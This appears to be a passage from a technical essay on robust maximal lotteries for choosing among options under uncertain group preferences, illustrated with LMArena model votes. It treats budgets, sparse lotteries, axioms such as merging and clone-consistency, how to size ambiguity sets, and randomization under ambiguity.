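So the chooser can replace every entry by its lower bound and solve one ordinary matrix game. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) describes a similar result for games with any number of players who all prepare for the worst case. If the uncertain payoffs lie in suitable intervals, the players can assume each payoff takes its lowest value.

Suppose each option in a three-option cycle beats the next by 0.2, plus or minus 0.1. Each winning margin is then at least 0.1 and each losing margin at least −0.3:

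| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| **B** | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **C** | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The entries for A over B and B over A add up to −0.2, but in a margin matrix they would add up to zero. No electorate can therefore produce the whole table, but the adversary only has to produce the column of one rival. The even lottery has an expected margin of (0 + 0.1 − 0.3)/3 = −1/15 in every column. If the rival also uses the even lottery, the expected margin is −1/15 in every row, so no lottery can guarantee more. The value of the game is therefore −1/15, which is a guaranteed win rate of 46.7%.

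More generally, if every interval extends δ on either side of its midpoint, the value is at least −δ, because a maximal lottery for the midpoints loses at most δ when every entry is within δ of its midpoint.

The averages of EN and ES also form an interval set, because only the margin between models 1 and 3 varies. When several margins vary, intervals can understate the value because they don't capture which margins move together. Suppose one group prefers model 1 to model 3 and model 3 to model 2, each by 0.4, and another group has both preferences reversed. Both groups are indifferent between models 1 and 2. An even lottery between models 1 and 2 ties with every rival in both groups, so the true value is 0. But if each of the two margins can lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, models 1 and 2 can both lose to model 3 at the same time. The value then falls to −0.2, and the lottery that attains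 it picks model 3 half the time. When the uncertainty comes from group weights, the larger program is worth the extra computation.

### Budgets and other constraints

Any linear condition on the lottery is just another line in the program. If option i costs b_i, a limit of B on the average cost is

Σ_i b_i p_i ≤ B

Khalaf and colleagues also mention minimum scores on an outside benchmark and limits on response time. The chooser could also maximize the robust value while limiting the loss under the reference weights, since the loss against each rival is linear in p.

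On LMArena, with all averages of the four language groups allowed and no budget, Khalaf and colleagues obtain a robust lottery that puts 36.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% on DeepSeek R1, 27.4% on an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% on Opus 4. At the models' listed prices, this lottery costs about $1.61 per million input tokens on average, and Opus 4, at $15, accounts for about $1 of that. A budget of $1.25, the price of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rule this lottery out. Because the budget limits only the average, a company that can never pay $15 would have to remove Opus 4 from its options.

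A budget can lower the guarantee. Suppose model 1 costs $3 per use, models 2 and 3 cost $1 each, and the true matrix is either EN or ES. The unconstrained robust lottery (2/3, 1/3, 0) costs about $2.33 per use. With a budget of $2, the chooser can pick model 1 at most half the time. English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others by 0.6, so the value falls from −0.2 to −0.3. Each extra dollar between $1 and $2.33 raises the guaranteed win rate by 15 percentage points, and money beyond that adds nothing. In any such program, the gain from an extra dollar never rises as the budget grows, because averaging the best lotteries for two budgets gives a lottery whose cost is within the average budget.

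If the rival has no such budget, the best achievable value may differ between matrices, and minimizing regret then requires a different program. For a finite set of matrices, the chooser first solves one linear program for each matrix to find the best achievable value v_k within the budget. A final program then maximizes t subject to

p'M^(k)e_a ≥ v_k + t for every group k and rival a

The largest regret is −t. In the $2 example, v_k is −0.3 for EN and 0 for ES. Every lottery that picks model 1 half the time has a robust value of −0.3, so the worst-case criterion cannot choose among them. The final program gives a single lottery, (5/12, 1/3, 1/4), with a largest regret of 0.05.

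### Lotteries that use few options

A limit on the number of options is not linear. Two lotteries may each use three models while their average uses six. Some near-optimal lotteries nevertheless use few options if the full list is long enough. Khalaf and colleagues proved that there is a lottery within ε of the robust game value that uses at most

max{(8/ε²) ln(4m), (32ρ²/ε²) ln(8mK)}

options, provided that ρ satisfies their condition for the small-shift formula.

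The proof draws s options at random from the robust lottery, with replacement, and forms a new lottery that gives each option a probability equal to its share of the draws. The new lottery uses at most s options. By the small-shift formula, this lottery can be worse than the original in two ways.

- Its average margin against some rival may be lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. By this inequality, the chance of a drop of more than ε/2 against a given rival is at most exp(−sε²/8), so the chance of such a drop against any of the m rivals is at most m times that.
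- The range across groups may be wider. If none of the mK expected margins moves by more than ε/(4ρ), the range grows by at most ε/(2ρ), which lowers the value by at most ε/2. The chance that some margin moves further is at most 2mK exp(−sε²/(32ρ²)).

If s is at least as large as the bound in the theorem, each of these chances is at most 1/4. So with probability at least 1/2, neither problem occurs and the new lottery is within ε of the best value. Because a random draw can succeed, a suitable lottery must exist, which completes the proof.

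An older result gives a simpler bound. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young proved that each player in a zero-sum game has a near-optimal strategy that picks with equal probability from a short list, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of the opponent's choices. Here the adversary has mK choices, one for each pair of a group and a rival. By their argument, some sample of about 2 ln(mK)/ε² draws lowers none of the mK expected margins by more than ε. No weighted average of the margins can then fall by more than ε either, so this bound holds for any ρ. It is the smaller of the two bounds unless there are more than 256m³ groups.

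Neither bound is informative for a leaderboard. With 23 models, four languages and ε = 0.1, which is five percentage points of win rate, the bound of Lipton and Young is about 900 options and that of Khalaf and colleagues is about 3,600, both far more than the number of models. Khalaf and colleagues say that their theorem supports the pattern of robust lotteries using few models, but it cannot explain the pattern for lists this short. The pattern also does not hold for games in general. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) cites a proof that optimal strategies in large symmetric games with random entries use about half of the options on average. That would be 11 or 12 of the 23 models, but the LMArena lottery uses four. The more likely reason is that votes are not random, and a few models do well against most of the others.

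No general theorem can improve much on Lipton and Young's bound. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that some games require a number of options within a constant factor of a version of that bound.

These results matter more when there are thousands of options. *Online Double Oracle* points out that linear programming becomes too slow for very large games, and that many approximate methods assume that a good strategy uses few options. A typical method solves the game for a short list of options, finds the best reply to that solution, adds it to the list and repeats. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so its developers adjust the answers' probabilities by gradient steps during training.

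## Which properties survive the move from one matrix to many

Much of the appeal of maximal lotteries comes from formal properties that hold when the chooser knows the preference matrix. Only some of these properties still hold when the single matrix is replaced with a set of matrices.

### Properties that carry over

A robust lottery always exists, because a lottery's robust value varies continuously with its probabilities and therefore reaches a maximum. Any mixture of two robust lotteries is also robust. Both lotteries have an expected margin of at least the robust game value against each rival under each matrix, so the mixture does too.

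The names of the options make no difference, because if we relabel the options in every matrix, the probabilities move with the labels. So if swapping A and B leaves the ambiguity set unchanged, some robust lottery gives them equal probability. To find one, we can take any robust lottery, swap the probabilities of A and B to get another robust lottery, and mix the two evenly. For example, if one group prefers A to B by 0.2 and another prefers B to A by 0.2, the chooser can toss a coin. In the earlier example with margins of 0.2 and 0.6, a swap would change the set, so B could get three quarters of the probability.

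Khalaf and colleagues define a robust Condorcet winner as an option that no rival beats under any matrix in the set. The lottery that always picks this option has a robust value of zero, the highest possible, so it is a robust lottery. When English speakers made up 60% of users and up to 10% of the weight could move, model 1 was a robust Condorcet winner.

This property is weaker than the one maximal lotteries have, because an option has to be unbeaten under every matrix in the set, not just under the chooser's best estimate. With a radius of 0.2, the robust lottery gives model 2 a probability of 1/11, even though model 1 is the Condorcet winner under the reference weights.

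A robust Condorcet winner is the only robust lottery if it beats each other option under at least one matrix. If a lottery sometimes picks another option j, the adversary can choose the robust Condorcet winner as the rival, along with a matrix under which that winner beats j. The lottery then loses whenever it draws j and never gains from its other draws, so its robust value is below zero.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose option 1 ties with options 2 and 3 in each of two groups, but the first group prefers 2 to 3 and the second prefers 3 to 2. Any lottery that includes option 3 loses to option 2 in the first group, and any lottery that includes option 2 loses to option 3 in the second. Option 1 is therefore the only robust lottery, although it never beats either of the others. Only lotteries that are maximal under every matrix have a robust value of zero, so the exact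 condition is that there is no other such lottery.

Robust lotteries also exclude an option y if some option x has a higher margin than y against every rival under every matrix. Moving y's probability to x would raise every expected margin, including the lowest. For example, a fourth model whose margins were always 0.1 below those of model 1 would get no probability. But a robust lottery can still include y when every group prefers x to y. The robust lottery for EN and ES includes model 2, although both groups prefer model 1.

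### Copies and variants

Khalaf and colleagues consider what happens when a developer adds versions of a model that are no better than the original, meaning that under every matrix their margin against every option is at most the original's. They prove that adding such versions does not change the other options' probabilities. Moving probability from an inferior version to the original never lowers an expected margin, and an inferior version does no more damage as a rival than the original does. The robust game value therefore stays the same, and the original and its versions share the probability that the original could have had alone. (If several lotteries were robust before, the same range of choices remains.)

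The result doesn't determine how to divide this probability. Suppose we add to EN and ES a model 2b that everyone ranks just below model 2. The two versions together get one third, and any division of that third is robust, because the adversary's best rivals are models 1 and 3, against which the two versions do equally well. The chooser could therefore give the whole third to model 2b, although everyone prefers model 2. (With the halved margins that consistent voters could produce, model 2b could still get 0.3.) Maximal lotteries avoid this because, as Brandl and colleagues note, they never give probability to an option that everyone ranks below another. A chooser with a robust lottery can fix the defect by moving model 2b's probability to model 2, which doesn't make the lottery less robust.

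Variants that groups rank differently cause a more serious problem. Suppose the sports club has two branches and doesn't know which will use a new building. In each branch, 60% of members prefer a climbing wall to a boathouse, so the robust lottery picks the wall with certainty. Now the club splits the wall proposal into an indoor wall and an outdoor wall. Everyone in the first branch prefers the indoor wall to the outdoor one, everyone in the second prefers the reverse, and the 60% still prefer either wall to the boathouse.

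| Choice | Worst case | Lowest expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor wall | Second branch, rival outdoor wall | −1 |
| Either wall with probability 1/2 | Either branch, rival its preferred wall | −0.5 |
| Boathouse | Either branch, rival either wall | −0.2 |

The robust lottery now picks the boathouse for certain, although a majority in each branch prefers either wall to it. No lottery has a better worst case. If the adversary uses the first branch with the indoor wall half the time and the second branch with the outdoor wall the other half, each wall averages −0.5 and the boathouse −0.2, so no lottery can average more than −0.2.

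The two walls are clones in the usual sense because they have the same margin against the boathouse within each branch. Khalaf and colleagues describe their own condition as strictly stronger than the usual one, but it doesn't cover this case, since neither wall is the inferior version in both branches. Someone who wanted the boathouse could even get it by proposing a second wall. Khalaf and colleagues are right to tell a general audience that robust lotteries are stable under "redundant" copies, but the lotteries are not stable when a developer releases one version tuned for English speakers and another for Spanish speakers.

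The effect depends on the size of the ambiguity set. If the building will serve both branches, with each supplying 30% to 70% of its users, an even lottery between the walls loses at most 0.2 and is still robust.

The same example shows that another property is lost. Brandl and colleagues note that if a maximal lottery gives some options no probability, it remains maximal when those options are removed, because having fewer rivals cannot make it lose. The club's robust lottery gives the outdoor wall no probability, but if the club withdraws that wall, the robust lottery switches from the boathouse to the indoor wall. This can happen because removing a rival can improve one choice's worst case more than another's.

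### Merging electorates

If two electorates share a maximal lottery, it is still maximal after they merge. For ambiguity sets, Khalaf and colleagues define merging as averaging every matrix in one set with every matrix in the other. They show that the property can then fail, using a counterexample with three matrices for three options.

| Margin | M_a | M_b | M_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 over option 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
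| Option 3 over option 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Option 3 over option 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under M_a everyone ranks option 3 first, then 2, then 1. Under M_b everyone ranks option 2 first, then 3, then 1. Under M_c everyone prefers option 1 to option 3, and half the voters rank option 2 first while the other half rank it last.

One town has the ambiguity set made up of M_a, M_b and their averages, and another has the set made up of M_a, M_c and their averages. The lottery (0, 1/2, 1/2) has a robust value of −1/2 in both towns, and no lottery does better in either:

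- In the first town, a lottery scores p_3 − 1 against option 3 under M_a and p_2 − 1 against option 2 under M_b. These add up to at most −1, so one of them is −1/2 or lower.
- In the second town, a lottery scores p_3 − 1 against option 3 under M_a and −p_3 against option 1 under M_c. These always add up to −1, so again one of them is −1/2 or lower.

Now the towns merge, with equal weight. The merged set consists of M_a, three even averages and everything between them.

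| Matrix in the merged set | Lowest margin of (0, 1/2, 1/2) | Lowest margin of (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| M_a | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Half M_a, half M_b | 0 | 0 |
| Half M_a, half M_c | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| Half M_b, half M_c | −1/4 | −1/3 |

The lottery the towns agreed on still guarantees only −1/2, a win rate of 25%. The lottery (0, 1/3, 2/3) guarantees −1/3, a win rate of 33.3%. It is the only robust lottery for the merged set, so merging the towns changes the choice even though both would have chosen the same lottery separately.

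Merging the towns changes which matrices are worst. Each town split the probability evenly because it had to guard against two equally bad matrices. One was M_a, which the merged electorate can still have in full because both towns may have it. The other was M_b in the first town and M_c in the second, and the merged electorate can have only a weakened form of either. The harm also came from different rivals, option 2 under M_b and option 1 under M_c, and the adversary must now choose one rival for the merged electorate. M_a therefore becomes the main danger, and the best protection against it is to put more probability on option 3.

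The example needs three options because with two, the robust lottery depends only on the ratio between the largest possible margins for A and for B. If two sets have the same ratio, so does their average. For instance, if one electorate has a group that prefers A by 0.2 and a group that prefers B by 0.6, and in another electorate these margins are 0.1 and 0.3, the robust lottery picks A a quarter of the time in both. After an even merger the largest margins are 0.15 and 0.45, and the lottery is the same.

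### What merging still guarantees

Although the shared lottery may no longer be the best, its guarantee does not get worse. Let p be robust for both sets, with robust game values v_1 and v_2, and let the first set have weight λ. For any two matrices M_1 and M_2 from the two sets,

min_q p'(λM_1 + (1 − λ)M_2)q ≥ λ min_q p'M_1q + (1 − λ) min_q p'M_2q ≥ λv_1 + (1 − λ)v_2

The first step holds because a single rival cannot do more damage than two rivals chosen separately, so the robust game value of the merged set is at least the average of the two original values. In the towns' case, this bound is −1/2 and the actual value is −1/3.

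Without a shared lottery, the bound can fail. Suppose that in one electorate, option 1 ties with options 2 and 3, and either everyone prefers 2 to 3 or everyone prefers 3 to 2, but we don't know which. In the other electorate, everyone prefers options 2 and 3 to option 1, and 2 and 3 tie. Each electorate has a value of zero, but merging them with equal weight gives a value of −1/4.

Khalaf and colleagues also show that merging causes no conflict when both sets have the same robust Condorcet winner, provided that it beats each rival under at least one matrix in each set. The result holds without this condition, and the shared choice can be a lottery over several options. If both robust game values are zero, a lottery that is robust for both sets is maximal under every matrix in either, so it is also maximal under every average. The conflict arises only when at least one electorate has no lottery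 that is maximal under all of its possible matrices.

### Whether a worst-case rule should respect merging

Merging and composition-consistency together single out maximal lotteries. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend that theorem to finite electorates and weaken one of its background conditions. They confirm that neither property is enough alone, since random dictatorship respects merging but not composition-consistency. They call merging one of the most natural requirements for changing electorates and cite fifteen works, from 1974 to 2024, as evidence of its wide acceptance. They also stress that it concerns only which outcomes are chosen and does not refer to lotteries. Merging is therefore hard to dismiss as a requirement that only someone who maximizes an average would accept. Robust lotteries lack both properties once there are several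 matrices, as the examples of the two climbing walls and the two towns show.

Khalaf and colleagues reply that a worst-case rule shouldn't have to satisfy merging, because mixing two sets can change which matrix is worst. A critic could say that this explains why the rule fails the requirement but doesn't justify the failure.

A better defense comes from the theory of ordinary zero-sum games. Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, ask what a player should do when a coin toss will decide which of two games is played. In one of their examples, the row player chooses between top and bottom and receives these payments:

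| | First game: left | First game: right | Second game: left | Second game: right | Average: left | Average: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In both games, playing top a third of the time gives the best guarantee, 4/3. But a player who has to move before the toss should always play top, which guarantees 2. The opponent's best strategy is to play left two thirds of the time in the first game and one third in the second, and an opponent who doesn't know which game it is cannot do both. Brandl and Brandt conclude that it is too demanding to require every strategy that is optimal in both games to remain optimal when the player moves before the toss. They require this only if the opponent also has a strategy that is optimal in both games.

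With a single margin matrix, the two players face the same problem, so whenever the chooser has an optimal lottery in common, the opponent does too, and the extra condition holds automatically. In the robust game, the opponent also controls the matrix, so a common optimal strategy for the chooser no longer implies one for the opponent. The failure of merging is therefore a normal feature of worst-case play against an opponent in a different position, and the people who made merging central to the case for maximal lotteries accept that failure in such games.

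This defense does not remove the problem, because adding votes together can cause it even when nobody averages every matrix in one set with every matrix in the other, as few users of a leaderboard would. Suppose a leaderboard collects its votes in two equal batches and guards against every average of the English and Spanish speakers' matrices. English speakers have the matrix M_a in both batches, while Spanish speakers have M_b in the first and M_c in the second. The lottery (0, 1/2, 1/2) is robust for each batch. When the operator combines the votes within each language, the Spanish matrix becomes an even average of M_b and M_c, and the only robust lottery is (0, 1/3, 2/3), so a lottery that is robust for both batches is not robust for the combined votes.

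This cannot happen when Brandl and Brandt's condition holds. In the robust game, the adversary's strategy is a distribution over pairs of a group and a rival option. If the same distribution is optimal for both batches, a lottery that is robust for both remains robust for the combined votes. The batches share an optimal distribution, for example, when every margin in the second is half as large as in the first. In the failing example, the adversary pairs Spanish speakers with option 2 in the first batch and with option 1 in the second.

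Agreement between two ambiguity sets does survive when the chooser is unsure which set is right and joins them into one. Because of the caution requirement, a lottery with the highest score for each set also has the highest score for the joined set. In the example of the two towns, (0, 1/2, 1/2) remains robust for a chooser who will serve one of the towns but doesn't know which, though not if the towns vote as one.

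Joining is arguably more relevant than merging to a worst-case chooser, because it combines possibilities rather than people. But leaderboards and elections do combine people, and there caution conflicts with respecting merging. The robust value is the only score that is cautious and matches the usual score when the matrix is known, and it does not respect merging when there are three or more options. A chooser who always uses the maximal lottery for the pooled matrix respects merging but gives up caution.

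Losing this property does limited harm when the lottery is a means to good results, because the chooser abandons an agreed lottery only for one with a better guarantee. It does more harm when people have to accept the procedure as fair, because under robust lotteries a planner can change an agreed result by redrawing electorates. If the two towns would each get the same lottery by voting separately, a planner who prefers option 3 can raise its probability from a half to two thirds by merging them.

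## How large the set should be, and what the guarantee covers

A robust lottery protects only against the matrices in the ambiguity set, and a larger set never raises the guarantee. The right size depends on what the chooser is unsure about. The votes may be a small sample, the electorate may change later, or groups that each have a claim on the chooser may disagree. Statistics can partly settle the size in the first case, but not in the other two.

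### Sampling error

Suppose a chooser polls n people at random from a population of K groups. The true group weights are w*, and the groups' shares of the sample are ŵ. Khalaf and colleagues calculate a radius around ŵ large enough to include w* with probability at least 1 − δ.

The share of group k in the sample has a variance of w*_k(1 − w*_k)/n, so on average it misses the true share by at most √(w*_k/n). The square roots of K shares that add up to one sum to at most √K, so

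average of Σ_k |ŵ_k − w*_k| ≤ √(K/n)

Replacing one person in the sample changes this sum by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a quantity is likely to stray from its average, and here it allows an extra √((2/n) ln(2/δ)). Khalaf and colleagues use the total as their radius, unless it exceeds one:

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) ln(2/δ))

If the true weights w* are in the set, the robust lottery's expected margin under w* is at least the robust game value. The maximal lottery for w* gives a lower bound on that value. It has a value of zero under w*. Every permitted weight vector is within 2ρ of ŵ in summed absolute difference over groups, and therefore within 4ρ of w*. No margin exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the maximal lottery for w* has a value of at least −4ρ under all permitted weights. The robust lottery's guarantee is at least as good, so its regret under w* is at most 4ρ.

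For the four language groups and 37,109 votes from LMArena, setting δ = 0.05 gives a radius of about 0.025. The regret is then at most about 0.10, or 5 percentage points of win rate.

Two changes tighten this bound by a factor of four. First, the sum of absolute differences is twice the share of weight that moves, so half the radius is enough to include w*. Second, we can compare the robust lottery with the maximal lottery for ŵ instead of w*, which halves the largest distance to the other permitted weights because ŵ is at the center of the set. Together they lower the bound on the largest regret to ρ, about 1.2 percentage points of win rate. But the maximal lottery for ŵ has the same bound, because the absolute differences between ŵ and w* sum to at most ρ. So if error in the group weights is the only concern, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a robust lottery to the pooled one.

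The theorem assumes that the votes are independent random draws from the population. But visitors to a website choose to come, and some may vote many times, so the real error could be larger. More importantly, the theorem assumes that each group's margin matrix is known exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a chooser needs about 740 votes to be 95% sure of one margin to within 0.1. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so the four languages have 1,012 margins. Estimating each margin this well would take almost 750,000 votes, 20 times as many as in the sample.

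To cover this error too, the chooser can give each margin an interval and use the lower bounds in the linear program. This can give a new option a surprisingly high probability. Suppose voters have compared A and B often enough to establish a tie, but nobody has compared either with C. If the lottery picks C with probability c, it could lose by up to c to A, or by up to 1 − c to C. The robust lottery makes these worst-case losses equal, so it picks C half the time. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this result by entering zero for pairs that nobody has compared, but this treats an unknown margin as a tie.

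### Changes in the electorate

Collecting more votes doesn't show how the electorate will change. If the sample weights may be off by r and the true weights may later shift by s, a radius of r + s covers both. For LMArena, r is about 0.012, so anyone who expects a shift of even five percentage points should base the radius mainly on that expectation.

Khalaf and colleagues plot each language's weekly share of the votes, and a chooser could use the largest past swing in these shares as the radius. But the LMArena votes cover only 14 weeks in 2025, and an electorate may change more when a product launches in a new country.

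A radius for the group weights also leaves out people who belong to none of the groups. Khalaf and colleagues use the four most common languages in their data, so they offer no guarantee to someone who writes in a fifth. Suppose a lottery has a robust value of V for the known groups, and a share s of future users belongs to an unknown group. In the worst case, everyone in the unknown group prefers the rival, and the expected margin falls to (1 − s)V − s. With V = −0.2 and s = 5%, that is −0.24, so the guaranteed win rate falls from 40% to 38%.

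### The same information, different sets

Even people who agree about what is possible may reasonably choose different sets. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the set of probabilities the information allows from the set a person guards against. Under their axioms, the second set lies within the first. With further axioms, the person shrinks the first set toward a central point, the Steiner point, until it is ε times its original size. If ε = 0, the person uses only the central point, and if ε = 1, the whole set. Gajdos and colleagues interpret ε as the person's aversion to imprecise information, so it is a matter of preference, not evidence.

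Each group's weight is also a probability, the chance that a randomly chosen user belongs to that group. Suppose the chooser knows EN and ES, the matrices of the English and Spanish speakers, but not the sizes of the groups. The central point is then an even split between the two groups.

| ε | Shares of English speakers guarded against | Robust lottery | Largest loss within these shares | Largest loss at any share | Average loss over all shares |
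|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 40–60% | (0.909, 0.091, 0) | 0.055 | 0.491 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | 25–75% | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0–100% | (0.667, 0.333, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

(At exactly 50%, some mixtures of models 1 and 3 are also maximal.) The last column averages the loss to the worst rival over all shares from 0% to 100%, treating each share as equally likely. On this measure, a little caution is better than none, and guarding against every share is the worst of the four policies. Guarding against every share is still the best policy for someone who cares only about the largest loss.

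*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) reports a similar disagreement in a problem where the decision-maker has to estimate how far vehicles are driven. On a scale where zero means trusting the estimate completely, an ambiguity set of size 0.36 had the best worst-case performance, but size zero had the best average performance when all possibilities were weighted equally.

### Groups that disagree

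When ρ = 1, every average of the groups' matrices is possible, so the sizes of the groups no longer affect the lottery. The lottery then depends heavily on how the chooser divides the voters into groups.

Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B. With two options, a robust lottery makes its largest possible losses to A and to B equal. If A's largest margin in any group is a and B's is b, the lottery picks A with probability a/(a + b). The table applies this formula to four ways of dividing the same voters.

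| Groups | Margin of A over B in each group | Probability of A | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters together | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |
| Young and old, half each | 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.75 | 42.5% |
| City (90%) and countryside (10%) | 0.3 and −0.7 | 0.3 | 39.5% |
| Each voter separately | 1 or −1 | 0.5 | 25% |

The voters' preferences are the same in every row, but the probability of A ranges from 0.3 to 1. Splitting a group cannot raise the guarantee, because the old group's matrix is an average of the new ones and so remains in the set. If each voter counts as a group and every option is somebody's favorite, the robust lottery gives every option the same probability, as it would if the chooser knew nothing about the voters.

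The egalitarian defense of ignoring group size is the earlier fairness argument, and it is strongest when the same group keeps losing. If the pooled vote always goes the city's way, people in the countryside never get what they want, although they may depend on the service just as much. Always choosing A gives them a win rate of only 15% against B. The robust lottery guarantees both groups 39.5%, which is less than the 50% city dwellers would have had with A.

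A majoritarian can object that most people lose. Choosing A gives 60% of voters their preferred option, while the lottery gives a randomly chosen voter their preferred option only 46% of the time. Nakada and colleagues discuss a theorem of Rae, Taylor and Fleurbaey, which implies that for yes-or-no votes, simple majority rule maximizes the average chance that voters get their way, whatever the probabilities of different preferences. The robust lottery also gives the countryside far more influence than its share of the voters would give it. Someone who pooled the votes would be willing to mix A and B only if the countryside made up exactly 30% of voters, three times its actual share.

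A smaller radius is a compromise that takes group size into account. If at most 20% of the weight can move, the countryside makes up at most 30% of the voters. A then ties with or beats B under every matrix in the set, so the robust lottery picks A for certain. But if small groups have a claim to protection, the smallest of them don't get it under this compromise.

The egalitarian argument also applies only to groups that have such a claim, and the available data may not identify them. LMArena's public data include no personal details, so Khalaf and colleagues had to group voters by the language of the prompt. They could choose the groups for another dataset, HUMAINE, because it records details such as age, ethnic group and politics. Since that choice can decide the outcome, the people who run a leaderboard should explain their groups before they count the votes. Otherwise, a developer whose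 model is popular with a narrow group has a reason to lobby for that group to get its own category.

### A weaker demand

For yes-or-no votes, the less demanding test of Nakada and colleagues avoids much of this dispute. It requires only that, under every distribution in the set, at least one voter gets their way more than half the time. They prove that a rule passes exactly when some choice of nonnegative weights on the voters puts the weighted average of their chances of getting their way above one half under every distribution at a corner of the set.

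The proof uses a table with a row for each voter and a column for each corner distribution. Each cell contains the voter's chance of getting their way, minus one half. A rule fails the test if some mixture of the columns leaves every row at or below zero. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, either such a mixture exists or some weighting of the rows makes every column positive, but never both. If every distribution is possible, each corner is a single pattern of votes, in which each voter either gets their way or does not. If a rule passes the test, the winning side therefore has more than half of the total weight in every pattern, so the rule is a weighted majority rule.

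If nine voters use a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, a proposal with five votes in favor and four against fails, and only the four get their way. When every vote splits like this and each voter is equally likely to be on either side, each voter gets their way only 4/9 of the time. The two-thirds rule therefore fails the test if the set includes this case. But it passes the test if the five-to-four split occurs less than 90% of the time and the voters are otherwise unanimous. Here too, a larger set is harder to satisfy. With nine voters, however, simple majority rule passes the test whatever the set contains, so a chooser who adopts it does not have to decide how large the set should be.

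This is possible because the test is easy to pass. Majority rule passes even if the same five people outvote the same four every time. With nine voters, a random rule that follows the majority only 51% of the time also passes, even though it overrules a unanimous vote almost half the time.

When the number of voters is even, ties prevent any rule that treats everyone alike from passing the test for every set. Majority rule with a casting vote, as used in the United States Senate, passes but gives one person extra power. The New Zealand House of Representatives keeps the status quo after a tie. That rule passes only a weaker test, in which the best-placed voter may get their way exactly half the time.

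### Before and after the draw

The robust lottery for EN and ES guarantees a win rate of 40%, but this is an average over the draw.

| Group and rival | Model 1 drawn (probability 2/3) | Model 2 drawn (probability 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers, rival model 1 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Spanish speakers, rival model 3 | 20% | 80% | 40% |

After the draw, the worst case is 20% whichever model comes up, which is no better than choosing model 1 without a lottery. The lottery helps because models 1 and 2 do badly in different situations, and the adversary must choose a situation before the draw.

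Economists have argued about this kind of protection since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they bet on. The worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler can account for this preference, which is called ambiguity aversion. Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that people who toss a coin to choose their color have a one-half chance of winning, whatever the second urn contains. The robust lottery also uses randomization to protect against uncertainty.

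*Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* shows that for every ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which a random decision does strictly better than any definite one. The randomizing device in that paper must be independent of all the uncertain factors, so for a robust lottery, neither the group nor the rival may depend on the draw. If a competitor learns which model came up and can choose both the market and the rival accordingly, the guarantee is only 20%.

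Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that Raiffa takes for granted how people evaluate the coin toss. If they consider each color of ball in turn, the toss gives them an even chance either way. If they instead consider heads and tails in turn, they end up with an uncertain bet in both cases, so the toss has achieved nothing. Saito regards both views as legitimate. His model gives a weight δ (unrelated to the error probability above) to the first view and 1 − δ to the second. For a robust lottery, this means maximizing

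δ V(p) + (1 − δ) Σ_i p_i V(e_i)

where V(e_i) is the robust value of picking option i for certain. Take the earlier example in which one group prefers A by 0.2 and the other prefers B by 0.6. Picking A for certain has a robust value of −0.6 and picking B has a value of −0.2. The robust lottery, which picks A a quarter of the time, has a value of −0.15. If the probability of A rises from zero toward one quarter, V(p) improves at a rate of 0.2, while the average value after the draw worsens at a rate of 0.4. The chooser should therefore use the lottery only if δ is above 2/3, and otherwise pick B for certain.

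The axioms behind worst-case choice do not settle which view is right. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion favors mixtures that give the average payoff in every state of the world, and a lottery provides such a mixture only on the first view. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out that the standard framework for these axioms implicitly assumes the ambiguity is resolved before the randomizing device, which they find too restrictive. In the model of *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), people choose how to perceive an ambiguous situation, and randomizing beforehand does not help because mixing two options can prevent them from using the perception that suits each one.

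The chooser also has to accept the result of the draw. Someone who judges options by their worst case sees a guarantee of 40% before the draw and 20% after it, so they have a reason to draw again whatever the result. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how people respond when somebody else carries out the draw. Participants could bet on white, with a known 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow, whose proportions were unknown. Some could also have a third party toss a coin to choose between green and yellow, which gives a 50% chance of winning. The results below are for participants who had watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other pointing out that the chance is still unknown once the coin has landed.

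| Choice after both videos | Without the coin option | With the coin option |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58% | 23% |
| Green or yellow | 42% | 21% |
| Coin | not offered | 55% |

Another video explained to participants without the coin option that they could toss an imaginary coin, but most chose white. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that some people want a randomizing device because they cannot commit to a random choice by themselves. They planned the comparison between the two columns only after seeing the data, and each column has no more than 60 participants. Still, the result suggests that a robust lottery is easier to accept if software makes the draw and nobody can overrule it. Almost a quarter of those with the coin option chose white, although white had a lower chance of winning.

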